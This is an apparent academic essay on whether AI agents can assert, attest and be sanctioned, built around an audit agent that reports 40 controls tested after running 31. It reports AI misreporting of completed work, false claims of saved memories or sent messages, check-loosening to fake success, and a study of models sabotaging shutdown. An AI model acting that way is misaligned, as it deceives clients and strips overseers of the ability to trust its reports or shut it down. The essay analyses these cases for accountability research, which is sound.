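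### What a signer needs before signing

Unlike commitment, which concerns what happens after a statement, a norm of assertion concerns what the speaker needs before making it. Timothy Williamson proposed that people should assert only what they know. This would explain why it sounds absurd to say "It is raining, but I don't know that it is raining", and why "How do you know?" is usually a fair reply to a claim. It would also explain why it seems wrong to tell someone flatly that their lottery ticket has lost when the only evidence is the long odds.

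Critics find this norm too strict. They argue that someone who says she has a cat at home has spoken properly even if thieves took the cat an hour ago. Jennifer Lackey proposed that people may assert what it is reasonable for them to believe, even if they don't believe it. In her best-known example, a teacher who believes in creationism tells her pupils that humans evolved from *Homo erectus* because she recognizes that the evidence supports this claim.

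Experiments have given conflicting results. In a 2013 study by John Turri, participants read about Maria, whose inventory wrongly listed a 1990 Rolex in her watch collection. Most said she should not tell a guest she owned one, which supports a norm requiring truth. Reuter and Brössel noticed in 2019 that Maria knew her inventory was sometimes wrong, and that Turri had asked what she "should" say instead of what she was permitted to say. When they changed both details, most participants sided with a norm like Lackey's. Markus Kneer found the same in several cultures. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the latest studies favor such norms, but the dispute is still open.

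A formal attestation seems to impose a norm close to Lackey's, with a few additions. An auditor might sign a statement that all 40 controls were tested, unaware that her assistant had forged nine of the test sheets so well that no reasonable check would have caught them. Williamson's norm forbids her to sign, because the statement is false and so she can't know it, but Lackey's norm permits it. The Sarbanes-Oxley certification rules are similarly lenient toward an officer deceived by a subordinate.

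The signer must also believe the statement. Lackey's teacher could teach evolution without believing it because the evidence was good, but an officer who privately thinks the accounts are false can't sign them for that reason. The signer must also correct the statement later if it proves wrong. Once the forged sheets come to light, the auditor must withdraw her line, however reasonable it was to sign. MacFarlane proposed a similar rule for all assertions. Finally, the signer needs stronger evidence when more is at stake. A cook who half remembers making a curry for vegans may tell a guest who mildly dislikes cheese that it contains none, but should not say so to a guest with a deadly allergy. An audit that a bank will rely on resembles the second case.

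An agent that reports running 40 tests when it ran 31 violates all of these norms. If an agent's transcript contains 40 test results, the agent has the evidence that Lackey's norm requires, whether or not it has beliefs.

### Giving the original reasons

A language model retains nothing from a conversation after it ends unless the surrounding software stores the text and supplies it again. If a client opens a new session and asks the model why a report it wrote gave a figure as 40, a model without the transcript can only write a plausible answer, which might describe a careful procedure that never took place.

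A model that has the transcript can list the 31 test commands and report that none of them concerned control 37. It reads the file as any outsider would, but a human auditor also depends mostly on her papers after six months. If she lost her memory in an accident but kept the papers, she could still defend her report control by control. Forgetting therefore doesn't prevent an AI from answering for its statement if someone has kept the transcript and given the model access to it.

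Finding out why the agent wrote "40" after running 31 tests is harder, because the transcript doesn't show the reason and the model's later explanation may be wrong. As long as the developer has kept the old model and the exact text it was processing, engineers can run that text through the model again and recompute its activations at the point where it wrote "40". Investigators can't replay a human's thinking this way, but the engineers would still have to interpret the activations.

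### Promises to answer later

An agent may end its report by promising to keep the results for future questions, even when it has no way to do so. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied promises of later action that nothing in an agent's tools or software could carry out. For example, a chatbot may offer to remind someone tomorrow, though it will not run again until the user writes to it. A client can spot such a promise right away by checking how the agent is set up.

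The researchers wrote or collected 293 requests that called for some later action, such as "Remember that I'm allergic to shellfish for next time". They gave these to four small open-weight models and to GPT-6.1 Sol, a much stronger model. When the small models had no tools and no information about how they were running, 37.2% of their replies contained an empty promise. Another 8.7% reported an action that had not happened, such as setting a reminder. GPT-6.1 Sol failed in 4.4% of its replies. It mostly told users it could not do what they asked.

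The small models did worst on requests to remember something for next time, where 82% of replies failed. A client who challenges a report later needs the AI to have this ability. Even with tools that could store memories, the small models said in 10.4% of replies that they had saved a preference when they had not. A short factual notice helped more. When it told models without tools that they ran only when the user wrote and remembered no past conversations, the small models' total failure rate fell from 45.9% to 25.0%, and GPT-6.1 Sol's fell to 1.7%.

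These figures depend on an automatic checker that flagged too many replies. Even when Tang and colleagues counted every disputed case in the models' favor, the small models' failure rate without tools was at least 31.5%. The checker was built on GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the models it checked.

Some of the empty promises were about other people, such as "A colleague will call you back" from an agent with no way to contact a colleague. A speaker can't commit someone else to something just by announcing it. If an agent writes that the audit team will answer questions about the report, that doesn't mean anyone on the team has agreed to do so. The client would learn more by asking the vendor how long it keeps transcripts and who will reply.

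### Holding firm and backing down

Commitment requires a speaker to stand by a true statement as well as withdraw a false one. Suppose the agent did test all 40 controls, but a manager who wants to blame the audit for the break-in insists that the agent can't have tested control 37. The agent should point to the test and stand by its statement. If it apologises and withdraws the statement, the client loses a sound finding because of an unsupported complaint.

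Agents do back down when they are wrong, as in the cases Yang and colleagues collected. But those cases include only false claims, so they can't show how often agents also abandon true ones. This matters because an admission is informative only if the agent would have stood by its claim had it been true.

*Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) offers some evidence about how AI agents treat their commitments under pressure. It placed agents in a simulated workplace chat, where an agent owed a promise to one person and other people joined the conversation. Only the person owed the promise should be able to release the agent. Smaller models kept promises even after that person had released them. Larger models, and models that reasoned before replying, dropped promises when anyone directly told them to. Nearly all the models obeyed a bystander who reinstated a promise. More capable models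 were therefore more responsive to instructions but no better at judging whose instructions to follow.

The agents did better when they had an explicit rule about who could release them from a promise and a ledger for recording each promise's status. The chats were scripted and most runs used a single sample, so the results may not carry over to real workplaces. Still, an agent that drops a promise because of what a bystander says might also drop an audit finding when the manager of the failing department objects. A similar ledger for findings could record the evidence for each one and who, if anyone, has shown it to be wrong.

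A withdrawal also has to reach the people who relied on the statement. An agent might tell the client that it never tested control 37, while a bank that had already received the same report is not told. A human auditor would write to the bank, but an agent can do so only if it has a tool for sending messages and a list of recipients. Some models also say they have sent notifications when they haven't, so the client should check that the correction went out.

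### New sessions and new models

When an AI writes a report, it isn't obvious what should count as the speaker. The trained model stays the same across sessions, but it may be running in thousands of them at once, and could tell one client that it had tested 40 controls and another that it had tested 31. A single session has one transcript and one report, but it ends. The product may keep its name for years while the developer changes the model it runs on.

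Replacing a model with a newer version can change the behavior a client depends on. GPT-6.1 Sol made fewer false claims than GPT-5.6 Sol in Sediqin and colleagues' tests, so it might give a more honest account of a report the older model wrote. But GPT-6.1 Sol didn't do the work behind that report, and a competitor's model could give the same account from the same transcript.

Organisations routinely answer for statements made by people who have since left. An audit firm, for example, still answers for a retired partner's report and keeps her papers in its archive. A company could likewise archive an AI agent's transcripts and promise to answer for the agent's reports. The duty would then belong to the company, and the report might count as the company's own statement, made through the agent, which philosophers call a proxy assertion.

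An AI with a transcript, a ledger and a way to contact readers could do much of what a good auditor does when challenged. Some philosophers argue that the AI would still not be answering for its statement.

### The argument from responsibility

*Authorship and ChatGPT* (van Woudenberg, Ranalli and Bracker, 2024) argues that ChatGPT can't assert anything because it can't take responsibility for what it writes. The paper uses the philosopher William Alston's analysis, on which a speaker asserts something by explicitly presenting it and taking responsibility for its truth. Taking responsibility means laying oneself open to blame if the statement is false. ChatGPT had more than once produced the sentence "The capital of The Netherlands is Rotterdam", when the capital is Amsterdam. Van Woudenberg and his colleagues hold that it asserted nothing, because blaming it would make no sense.

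They point out that when a text has a named author, readers know who must explain and justify it. The developer doesn't automatically take on that role. They compare the developer to a publisher, who makes a book possible but doesn't have to defend each claim in it. A text without an author can gain one if someone adopts it as their own, for example by signing it. Until someone does, nobody has to answer the client's question about control 37.

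Van Woudenberg and colleagues consider a case in which ChatGPT promises a student a clearer essay. If the essay is no clearer and ChatGPT apologises, it seems to be taking part in the practice of promising. They reply that it has only matched its words to what people usually write and do. A promise places the speaker under an obligation, and they think only something with a will can obligate itself. They make this claim about current systems and leave open whether a future AI could be different.

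Van Woudenberg and colleagues also argue from Williamson's norm that ChatGPT can't assert because it can't know anything. They reason that it learned from texts that mix truth with error, so it is right only by luck. This argument is weaker against today's agents. When an agent has just run 40 tests and copied down the results, its report is accurate because of the tests. The argument from responsibility doesn't depend on this point, since they hold that even a system designed to be truthful could not take responsibility.

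The best reply, in the spirit of Brandom's account, treats commitment as a social standing instead of an act of will. A company has no will in the psychological sense, yet people hold it to its contracts. It is obligated because others are entitled to demand performance and have ways of getting it. If that is enough for commitment, nothing about the inner workings of a language model rules it out. But an AI agent lacks a company's assets, officers and legal identity. A client who tries to hold the agent to its word cannot summon anyone or collect anything from it, and whether any sanction could change this is a further question.

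Another reply is to separate authorship from responsibility. The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises academic journals, excludes AI tools as authors because "they cannot take responsibility for the submitted work". A post on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics (2024) objects that AI systems already do work that would earn a person co-authorship in some contexts, such as thinking up objections to an argument and rebuttals to them. This may be a good reason to credit an AI on a research paper, but it doesn't help with an attestation, which differs from a draft because someone answers for it.

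### The argument from respect

A different argument starts from how people treat chatbots. In *Logic and Conversation*, the philosopher Paul Grice described conversation as a cooperative activity with a shared purpose. Almotahari (2025) builds on this in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, and argues that a cooperative speaker considers the listener's goal and tries to get things right for the listener, an attitude he calls discursive respect. When people work together, this respect must be mutual, because someone who receives it without returning it is taking advantage of the other person.

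Almotahari argues that if a language model had discursive respect for its users, they would owe it the same. He thinks they clearly don't. Someone who walks away while another person is mid-sentence owes that person an explanation or an apology, but someone who closes the browser tab while a chatbot is responding owes it nothing. He concludes that the model has no discursive respect and can't be a cooperative speaker. It therefore can't assert, because assertion in his sense is speech that, when all goes well, passes on knowledge through cooperation.

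The argument is weak where it moves from what users owe the model to what the model does for them. As far as anyone can tell, closing the tab doesn't harm the model. That might be why no apology is due, even if the model was reliably working toward the user's goal. Almotahari accepts part of this. He suggests that models are owed no respect because disrespect can't harm them, and that his verdict would change if they became vulnerable in the right way. He would add that a disposition which creates no duty to reciprocate isn't really respect. But an auditor's client mainly wants the auditor to get things right, which has little to do with whether insults can harm the auditor.

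Attestations also don't depend on respect between the parties. Investors can rely on a finance chief's certificate without believing that the finance chief cares about their goals, because fixed wording, a named signer and legal penalties give them other grounds. An auditor's signature binds her just as firmly if she despises her client. Almotahari uses "assertion" in a technical sense, and grants that reliable signals can pass on knowledge without any respect. A client could therefore learn about the controls from a reliable agent, as one learns the time from a clock, without the agent having given its word.

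He then questions whether language models understand their own sentences. Understanding what it is to win at chess includes knowing to aim for it, and he thinks understanding truth similarly includes knowing to aim for true statements. If models can't aim to get things right for a listener, it is doubtful that they understand what it is for a sentence to be true. A client can set this doubt aside when reading a report. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) argues that a chatbot's sentences have meaning through the conventions of the language, even if the chatbot has no intentions or mental states. The word "40" in the report therefore means 40, and the client can show that the line is false whatever the model understood.

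### Giving the grounds in advance

Jülich (2026), in *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act*, proposes that AI systems' statements on matters such as law, health and politics come with their grounds. Journalists and experts can usually be held to account after they speak, through corrections, lawsuits and damage to their reputations. An AI system's verdict may reach the public with no one clearly answerable for it later, so he wants people to be able to challenge its grounds as soon as it appears.

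Under his rule, a system may flatly assert or deny a claim only if it can present a certificate, a structured record of its grounds that auditors can check and the people affected can contest. If the system has an adequate certificate for exactly one side, it may assert or deny the claim accordingly. If it has one for neither side or for both, it must return "Undetermined" and give the reason.

The idea comes from the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, who held that mathematicians may claim that something exists only if they can construct it. The rule is stricter than Williamson's norm or Lackey's, because both let a speaker rely on indirect grounds without producing an example.

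Jülich illustrates the rule with an invented scandal. A cabinet secretary has leased public oil reserves on generous terms, amid rumors of gifts from company executives, and a citizen asks a chatbot whether the secretary is seriously corrupt. The chatbot uses a published standard that divides the charge into parts. The secretary must have held office, awarded the leases below market value, and received a benefit worth at least $500,000 in exchange, and an official body must have found that the exchange took place.

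At first the records show only that the secretary held office and awarded the leases. Incomplete documents put the benefit between $300,000 and $800,000, so it could be above or below the threshold. The chatbot answers "Undetermined" and lists what is missing. An ordinary chatbot might have called corruption "likely", which many readers would take as a verdict.

A congressional committee later reports, based on subpoenaed documents and sworn testimony, that the payments bought the favorable terms. Better records now put the benefit between $760,000 and $840,000, entirely above the $500,000 threshold. The chatbot has support for every part of the charge and no certificate for the opposite view, so it asserts that the secretary's conduct meets the standard. The citizen accepts the committee's finding but asks who set the threshold and why. The citizen can see that choice in the certificate,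 but the institutions that made it have to defend it.

To deny the charge, the chatbot would need grounds that rule out every act and every payment that could count as corruption under the standard. A lack of evidence would not be enough. An innocent person may therefore remain "Undetermined" for a long time, which Jülich acknowledges can itself look like suspicion. He suggests also testing narrower allegations about a particular act and payment, which are easier to refute.

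He also proves that some systems need "Undetermined" as an answer. If a system could answer yes or no to every case within its scope, always with a valid certificate proving or refuting the claim, anyone could settle any of those cases by running the system and reading the certificate. The system would therefore be a complete decision procedure for the question. Where no such procedure exists within the system's limits, it can't always give a certified yes or no. A developer who insists on definite answers has to issue some without certificates, treat missing proof as disproof, or remove the hard cases from the system's scope.

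For the access-control report, a certificate would list each of the 40 controls with its test command and result. An agent with records of only 31 tests could not assert that all 40 controls were tested. If the log covers all the testing anyone did, the claim is false and the agent may deny it. If someone might have tested controls outside the logged run, the agent has to return "Undetermined". Six months later, the client could look up the entry for control 37 even if the developer had deleted the model.

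The rule works best on reports with a fixed form. In free text, a system must first identify which claims it is making, and Jülich doesn't offer a way to do this. Omissions are also a problem, because a report that never mentions the nine untested controls contains no false claim for a certificate to block. A form that requires both the number of controls tested and the total would show that some were untested.

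A certificate doesn't make anyone responsible for the statement, and Jülich argues that accepting responsibility doesn't supply grounds for it. A company that signs the statement about 40 controls after testing only 31 is answerable for it but has no evidence for the other nine. If there is a complete log of 40 passing tests but nobody has signed it, there is evidence but nobody is answerable. Suppose the client objects that the test of control 37 tried only one wrong password. The log shows that this was the test, but nobody has a duty to defend it as adequate or to withdraw the report.

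## Whether an AI can be sanctioned for a false statement

If an audit report says control 37 was tested and the client learns that it wasn't, the client may want more than an explanation. A human auditor has a reason to count the tests properly before signing, because she could lose her job, licence or savings. An AI agent has none of these to lose. Butlin and Viebahn argue in *AI assertion* (2025) that current language models can't assert anything in their own right, because nobody can sanction them.

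### Butlin and Viebahn's argument

Butlin and Viebahn set two requirements for assertion. The first is that a speaker's outputs have a descriptive function, which means roughly that they are supposed to be true or informative. A model trained only to predict text doesn't meet this requirement, because its sentences are only supposed to be likely continuations. Developers usually then train the model further for a narrower purpose, which is called fine-tuning. A model fine-tuned to give correct answers, or to keep to its sources, may meet the requirement.

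Work reports are a harder case than factual answers. Smyth and colleagues suspect that graders reward claims of completeness. If they are right, and if training determines an output's purpose, the line about 40 controls may be there to satisfy a grader, not to describe the tests.

The second requirement is that those who deal with the speaker can sanction it. Butlin and Viebahn derive this from the idea that assertion is a social practice with norms. A norm is in force for a speaker, they think, only if others can penalise the speaker for breaking it. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, set out the three elements of this kind of sanction:

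1. Listeners keep track of the speaker's credibility.
2. The speaker is sensitive to this.
3. Losing credibility is bad for the speaker.

Chatbots can have the first two. Users can notice how often a chatbot is right and whether it contradicts itself, and OverclaimBench does something similar for twelve models. Developers also train a model toward answers that people rated highly, so human judgements of its credibility shape what it writes later.

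Butlin and Viebahn argue that the third element is missing in LaMDA, a Google language model, and Sparrow, a chatbot from Google's research company DeepMind. In a passage that Löhr quotes in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, they grant that people can give these systems low ratings and feed the ratings back to them. But they say "such systems do not have interests of their own", so nothing can be good or bad for them.

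To show why interests matter, Butlin and Viebahn imagine a thermometer with a button that people press when a reading is wrong. After enough presses, it cleans and recalibrates itself. People track its credibility and it responds to the presses, but it seems odd to call this a punishment or to call the readings assertions. Butlin and Viebahn don't define interests, but they suggest that to have them, a system would probably need to be conscious or to care about some properties of itself or its surroundings.

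One objection is that some humans don't care about their credibility either. A bankrupt auditor on her last day of work may not care what anyone thinks of her, but when she says she tested 40 controls, she is still making an assertion. Butlin and Viebahn could reply that losing credibility would be bad for her whether she cares or not, because she still needs people to believe her in the rest of her life.

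Williams and Bayne object that assertion comes in degrees. A toddler who answers "zoo!" when someone asks about her day is doing something close to asserting, even though losing credibility isn't bad for her in any robust sense. They call this proto-assertion and think chatbots do it too. A thermometer doesn't qualify because it can't defend a reading, explain it, or switch from stating things to asking about them.

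This seems a fair description of chatbots, but it doesn't give a client the accountability an attestation requires. Adults also correct young children and learn from what they say, but they don't accept a young child's signature on an audit.

### Retraining and withdrawal

After a false report, a developer can retrain the model, restrict its tools or withdraw it. These responses may only be repairs, even though they look like discipline. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) describes four remedies people expect when a public service fails: correcting the error, compensating those it harmed, preventing a repetition, and sanctioning whoever was responsible. In the access-control case, someone can test the nine remaining controls, the vendor can compensate the client for the break-in, and the developer can retrain the model to count its tests. These steps would help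 the client without sanctioning the agent.

DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, calls such adjustments engineering feedback. He compares an AI agent with a scientist tempted to loosen a check so that a failing simulation appears to succeed. The scientist knows that her institution may discipline her, and this affects her decision. When an agent loosens the check, people investigate and change the software afterwards, but the agent had no career or professional standing at stake when it acted.

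DeBardeleben also distinguishes predicting a consequence from bearing it. An agent may predict that loosening the check will hide an error and loosen it anyway, if the agent is rewarded for finishing the simulation. Better prediction could help it find shortcuts whose harms appear later.

Retraining can change behavior more reliably than punishment does, because a developer can alter every copy of a model at once. This is a good reason to retrain, but it doesn't make retraining a sanction. A threat of retraining would deter a model only if the model took the threat into account and retraining would hinder one of its goals.

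A client who catches a false report also can't order the retraining, although Butlin and Viebahn's second requirement concerns sanctions by those who deal with the speaker. The client can only complain to the developer, which may decide that the problem isn't serious, as xAI did when its coding model exceeded the company's own limit for lying.

Withdrawing the model costs the vendor its fees but does not penalize the model unless the model has a goal that depends on staying in use. *No One to Blame* (2026) argues that better engineering cannot remove this "sanction incapacity" because AI systems have no consciousness, no concept of punishment and no ability to learn from sanctions. The last claim is too strong, since training on negative feedback changes what models do, whether or not it counts as punishment.

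Deletion looks more like a punishment. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) proposes that an AI with legal rights should face trial after causing serious harm, with an agent to represent it and permanent destruction as a possible penalty. This would be a poor remedy for a false attestation, because engineers could no longer rerun the model to find out why it wrote "40", and the client would still have to pay for the break-in.

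### Whether a sanction must hurt

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Count AIs* that a sanction can influence something that feels nothing. An AI agent pursues a goal and changes its approach when it meets an obstacle or a drawback. If a legal penalty makes the goal harder to reach, a competent agent that learns of the penalty while working will avoid the act that triggers it. Arbel and colleagues note that even *E. coli* bacteria change course to avoid toxins. For sceptical readers, they built an online simulation in which real language models respond to changing legal payoffs.

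On this view, the test is whether the agent behaves as if it had interests. Butlin and Viebahn require a sanction to be actually bad for the speaker. An agent with lasting goals may pass both tests, because it might count as caring about its surroundings. If it passes only the first, a client can still use a penalty that changes its conduct, but the penalty wouldn't make the agent's report an assertion in Butlin and Viebahn's sense.

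Whether a penalty can influence an agent therefore depends partly on whether the agent has lasting goals and memory. An agent that stops running when it delivers its report has no later work for a penalty to disrupt. Another agent might look after a client's security for years, with its own budget for tests and a record of its past penalties. Losing half that budget over a false report would give it a reason to be more careful in the next one.

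Some evidence suggests that models' behavior depends on what they expect to happen to them. Arbel and colleagues cite experiments from 2025 in which Palisade Research, a safety group, tested whether models would let someone shut them down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. When the researchers told the models that they were the only copy and would never run again if shut down, resistance increased among those that had already shown it. The models may have been reacting to the wording rather than protecting anything they cared about. In either case, the threat made these models less obedient, whereas a sanction should make them more obedient.

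### The comparison with companies

The law already punishes entities that feel nothing, such as corporations. In 1909 the US Supreme Court upheld the criminal conviction of the New York Central railroad for what its employees had done. The economist Gary Becker later argued that sanctions deter corporations. Shareholders bear the loss from a fine, and directors may respond by replacing managers or tightening controls.

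Fines on companies show that a sanction doesn't have to cause pain to the entity that receives it. However, fines work on companies because they own assets that a court can seize, last long enough for a court to reach them, and employ people whose pay and jobs depend on what happens to the company. Those people can consider the risk of a fine before the company acts.

An AI agent would need substitutes for all of these. At present, if an AI makes a false report, the company that made or used it pays any fine. DeBardeleben agrees that such fines are often necessary, but points out that they affect the AI only through the company's choices about how to use it. He thinks the company should also adopt controls that work before the agent acts, because otherwise liability will mainly apply after the damage is done.

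### A deterrence sum

Some simple arithmetic shows how much a speaker must have to lose. Suppose that a false certificate would gain its speaker $200,000 and that there is a one in ten chance of someone catching it. The expected penalty is a tenth of the actual penalty, so it outweighs the gain only if:

penalty > $200,000 ÷ 0.1 = $2,000,000

This assumes the speaker cares only about the average outcome. If a court also takes back the $200,000, that amount counts toward the $2 million.

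A court cannot collect more than the speaker has. If a false statement has a 10% chance of being fined, a speaker with $50,000 faces an expected loss of at most $5,000, however large the fine, and a speaker with no assets faces no expected loss.

| What the speaker can lose | Expected loss | Expected profit from the false certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | $200,000 |
| $50,000 | $5,000 | $195,000 |
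| $550,000 | $55,000 | $145,000 |
| $2,000,000 | $200,000 | $0 |

Catching more false certificates also helps. If clients compared every report with the transcript and caught nine in ten of the false ones, a penalty of about $222,000 would be enough to deter a false one. But better detection alone can't deter the speaker with $50,000. Even if certain to be caught, it would come out $150,000 ahead unless a court took back the gain.

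The Sarbanes-Oxley penalties include prison. This partly solves this problem for human signers, because an officer with no savings can still be imprisoned, but no comparable penalty exists for an AI.

A fine can deter only a speaker who weighs gains against losses. The agents in OverclaimBench falsely claimed to have done full reviews even though nobody had offered them anything for saying so, and a fine can't deter an agent from a miscount it hasn't noticed. Fining the vendor could still help in such cases, because the vendor can pay someone to check the count.

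### Bonds and who pays for them

A bond is money that a party sets aside and loses if its statement proves false. It ensures that a penalty can be collected, because the money is already there. A speaker with $50,000 of its own would need a bond of more than $1.95 million to make the false certificate unprofitable. A bond of $500,000 would raise its expected loss to only $55,000.

An AI agent with no assets can't post a bond, so the vendor has to post one. If tying up $2 million costs the vendor 5% a year, the bond costs $100,000 a year even when every report is true. The vendor will probably pass this on in its fees, which would add $100 per report if it issues 1,000 reports a year.

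The vendor loses the $2 million bond if someone proves a report false, so it has a reason to test its agent, keep transcripts and check reports before they go out. The bond gives the agent itself no incentive unless the vendor also makes the bond matter to the agent's goals. The vendor's incentive may be enough for the client, since the vendor has more control over the agent than the client does.

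One bond can't safely cover a large number of reports. Suppose a vendor's agent issues ten false certificates, each with an independent one in ten chance of discovery, and the vendor keeps the $2 million in gains. The chance of at least one discovery is about 65%, so if a single $2 million bond covers all ten, the expected loss is only about $1.3 million. The vendor would need a separate bond for each certificate, or a larger one for the whole set. This matters more for AI than for human auditors, because an agent can write thousands of reports in the time an auditor takes to write one.

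### Compulsory insurance

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) suggests requiring AI agents to have registered capital or insurance to cover the damage they might do. It calls the scheme a "digital peculium", after the Roman legal term for a fund that the head of a household let a slave or child manage. People who traded with the slave could usually recover only as much as the fund contained, plus any benefit that had reached the master.

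Insurance compensates victims well but may not deter false statements. Suppose that one certificate in 100 is false, that a tenth of the false ones are caught, and that the insurer pays $2 million for each one caught. The average payout is $2,000 per certificate. If the insurer charges every vendor this price, a vendor that gains $200,000 when its agent issues a false certificate keeps $198,000 after paying for the insurance.

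The insurer can restore the deterrent by charging careless vendors more, or by refusing to pay for deliberate fraud. It has to know which vendors are careless, so it might insist on seeing transcripts or testing the agents itself. With its own money at stake, an insurer could check vendors better than a client who sees only the final report. But refusing to pay for fraud would leave the victim uncompensated, unless the law made the insurer pay first and recover the money from the vendor later.

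### Public track records

A good reputation can serve the same purpose as a bond. If a vendor expects to lose more than $2 million in future fees when people discover a false certificate, it has the same reason to be careful as if it had posted a $2 million bond.

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) describes how agents that trade with one another could be sanctioned. An agent that breaks a rule loses points, and a low score makes others less likely to choose it for valuable transactions. Repeated violations bring heavier penalties, including longer periods of exclusion. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a similar scheme. Once someone had verified a breach, everyone who deals with the offending agent would limit what it may do until it had put things right. According to the paper, nobody knows whether disapproval from other agents changes an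 agent's later conduct.

The main weakness of sanctioning an AI is that it can easily get a new identity. A sanctioned agent could copy itself and obtain new credentials, whereas a person who loses her reputation can't readily become someone else. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* compares such an agent to a "phoenix company", which owners set up to carry on a failed business without its debts.

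*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) describes a related dilemma about what to punish. If the penalty applies to a single session, the user can open another one, but if it applies to the whole model, it also affects thousands of uninvolved sessions. Giving each agent an identification number doesn't help if anyone can register another.

A track record works better as a sanction when it belongs to a vendor, because a vendor's name and customers are expensive to replace. A vendor can change its name, but not in a few seconds. Records for individual models are still useful to clients, even if no one is punished. A client who knows that a model falsely claims full reviews in a third of its runs can check its reports more closely. However, the developer may replace the model before its record is long enough to be informative.

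### Giving AI legal personality and assets

A legal person is anyone or anything, such as a company, that the law allows to own property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. In 2024 Salib and Goldstein used game theory to argue that giving AIs such rights would help deter them from causing harm. If an AI owns something and expects to gain from future dealings, a court can penalize it by taking these away.

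With Arbel, they have since proposed a new kind of company called an algorithmic corporation, or "A-corp", which humans would own and AIs would run. It would work as follows:

1. A human owner registers the A-corp under his or her own name in a public registry.
2. The owner gives an AI manager a digital credential, which proves that an action comes from the A-corp.
3. The manager can use the A-corp's money, make contracts, and give other AIs limited permissions, such as authority to spend up to $10,000.
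4. Anyone dealing with one of these AIs checks its credential against the registry.
5. If the A-corp causes harm, the victim can sue it and collect from its assets.

Arbel and colleagues expect this to influence the AIs because almost any goal requires money, and an AI can't run without computing power. Managers who want to keep the A-corp's resources would avoid lawsuits and share control only with AIs that have the same goals. Badly managed A-corps would eventually run out of money.

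The scheme also addresses the problem of whom to punish. Arbel and colleagues imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, where Anna always gets the blame for what Betty does. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't change Betty's behavior. If each twin is happy as long as either of them succeeds, the law has to punish both. Similarly, penalties on AIs have to fall on a group that shares goals, and Arbel and colleagues hope A-corps would sort AIs into such groups.

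If an A-corp had issued the access-control report, the client would know whom to sue and who owned it. The credential would prove that the A-corp had issued the report, but not that anyone had tested all 40 controls. Whether the client could recover its losses would depend on how much the A-corp owned. Arbel and colleagues expect people making important deals to refuse A-corps that couldn't cover the damage. A bank that received the report from the client would have had no chance to refuse. Arbel and colleagues note a similar problem for accident victims, who never chose to deal with the AI that harmed them, and want the law eventually to require A-corps for AIs that take significant actions in public.

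They argue for direct penalties on the grounds that supervision has limits. The employer at a large shop often can't know that an employee plans a murder, while the employee can prevent it by not committing it. Similarly, a careful vendor may not be able to check each step an agent takes. This argument is weaker for attestations because, although a vendor can't easily read an agent's plans, it can count the tests in a transcript before it releases a report.

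### Objections to giving AI something to lose

An A-corp's legal personality could weaken deterrence by protecting the people behind it. Suppose an owner sets one up with $50,000, lets it issue the false certificate, and withdraws the $200,000 gain before anyone notices. If the client can sue only the A-corp, the client can recover at most $50,000. The owner's expected loss is then $5,000, whereas it might have been $200,000 without the A-corp.

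*How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) raises this worry about manufacturers. It replies that employers can still be liable for their employees and parents for their children, so an AI's liability need not remove anyone else's. Arbel and colleagues would similarly hold A-corp owners responsible for harm they could reasonably have prevented. But they also want the law to allow AI agents to be held liable "instead of" the humans behind them. Clients would be better protected against false attestations if the A-corp's liability were always in addition to the owner's, and if the law required the A-corp to hold a minimum amount of assets.

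DeBardeleben also warns that an AI with a strong interest in its own survival might resist shutdown or hide its defects to keep its authority. In the deterrence calculation, if hiding false certificates halves the chance of discovery to 5%, the necessary penalty doubles to $4 million. Human fraudsters also hide evidence, as Miller did, but an AI agent may have access to the files that would expose it, so someone else would have to keep the transcript.

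*Superintelligence and Law* (2026) gives three more reasons for doubt. Developers may not want to build agents that respond to sanctions, because the sanctions could lose them business. Humans may become unable to disable agents that are more capable than they are. And the motives of AI agents may differ so much from those of people and companies that threats don't deter the agents. The first reason already applies to agents that write reports, since a vendor whose agent says nine of 40 tests are missing may lose the sale to a vendor whose agent claims all 40 are there.

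### What the law allows now

Lawmakers have mostly declined to make AI a legal person. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested "electronic personhood" for autonomous systems. According to *Algorithmic Criminal Liability in Greenwashing* (2025), critics replied that an AI has no assets of its own and that nobody can jail it or fine it separately from the company that owns it. *Operational Agency* (2026) likewise calls such an AI potentially "judgment-proof", meaning a court could order it to pay but the victim would collect nothing. It also cites 2019 advice to the European Commission, which recommended holding existing people and companies liable and warned against giving AI a separate legal personality.

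In the United States, Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws against legal personhood for AI. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, requires company directors to be human. Wyoming and Tennessee recognise organisations that make decisions through software, and Arbel and colleagues think that going from there to A-corps would be a modest step.

Until a legislature takes that step, an AI can't own money for a court to collect. To recover its losses from the break-in, the client has to find a person or company that is liable for the report.

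## When others may rely on an AI's statement

A company that is liable for the access-control report isn't necessarily liable to everyone who reads it. The client might show the report to a bank, which might lend money because of it, and an intruder might then get in through control 37. The bank has to decide before lending whether the line about 40 controls is a good reason to believe anything, and a court has to decide after the loss whether the bank was entitled to rely on it.

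### A speaker's word and an instrument's reading

People rely on thermometers and doctors in different ways. *The Inconsistency Critique* (Petruzella, 2025) explains the difference with terms from the philosophers Edward Craig and Miranda Fricker. A thermometer is a "mere source" of information. People check whether it is calibrated, but not whether it is honest. A doctor is an "informant". Her patients ask whether she is sincere and well placed to know, challenge her, and treat it as significant if she takes something back.

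Petruzella argues that people usually treat AI systems as informants, because they argue with chatbots, accept their corrections and get frustrated by evasive answers. His evidence is mostly the reader's own experience and the fact that chatbots are designed to apologise and correct themselves. He may well be right about what people do, but people also argue with satellite navigation, so arguing with a chatbot doesn't by itself show that they treat it as an informant.

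If the client treats the line about 40 controls as an instrument reading, it is only as reliable as the agent is accurate on such jobs. Taking the line as an assurance also lets the client demand reasons from whoever gave it.

### Assurance and evidence

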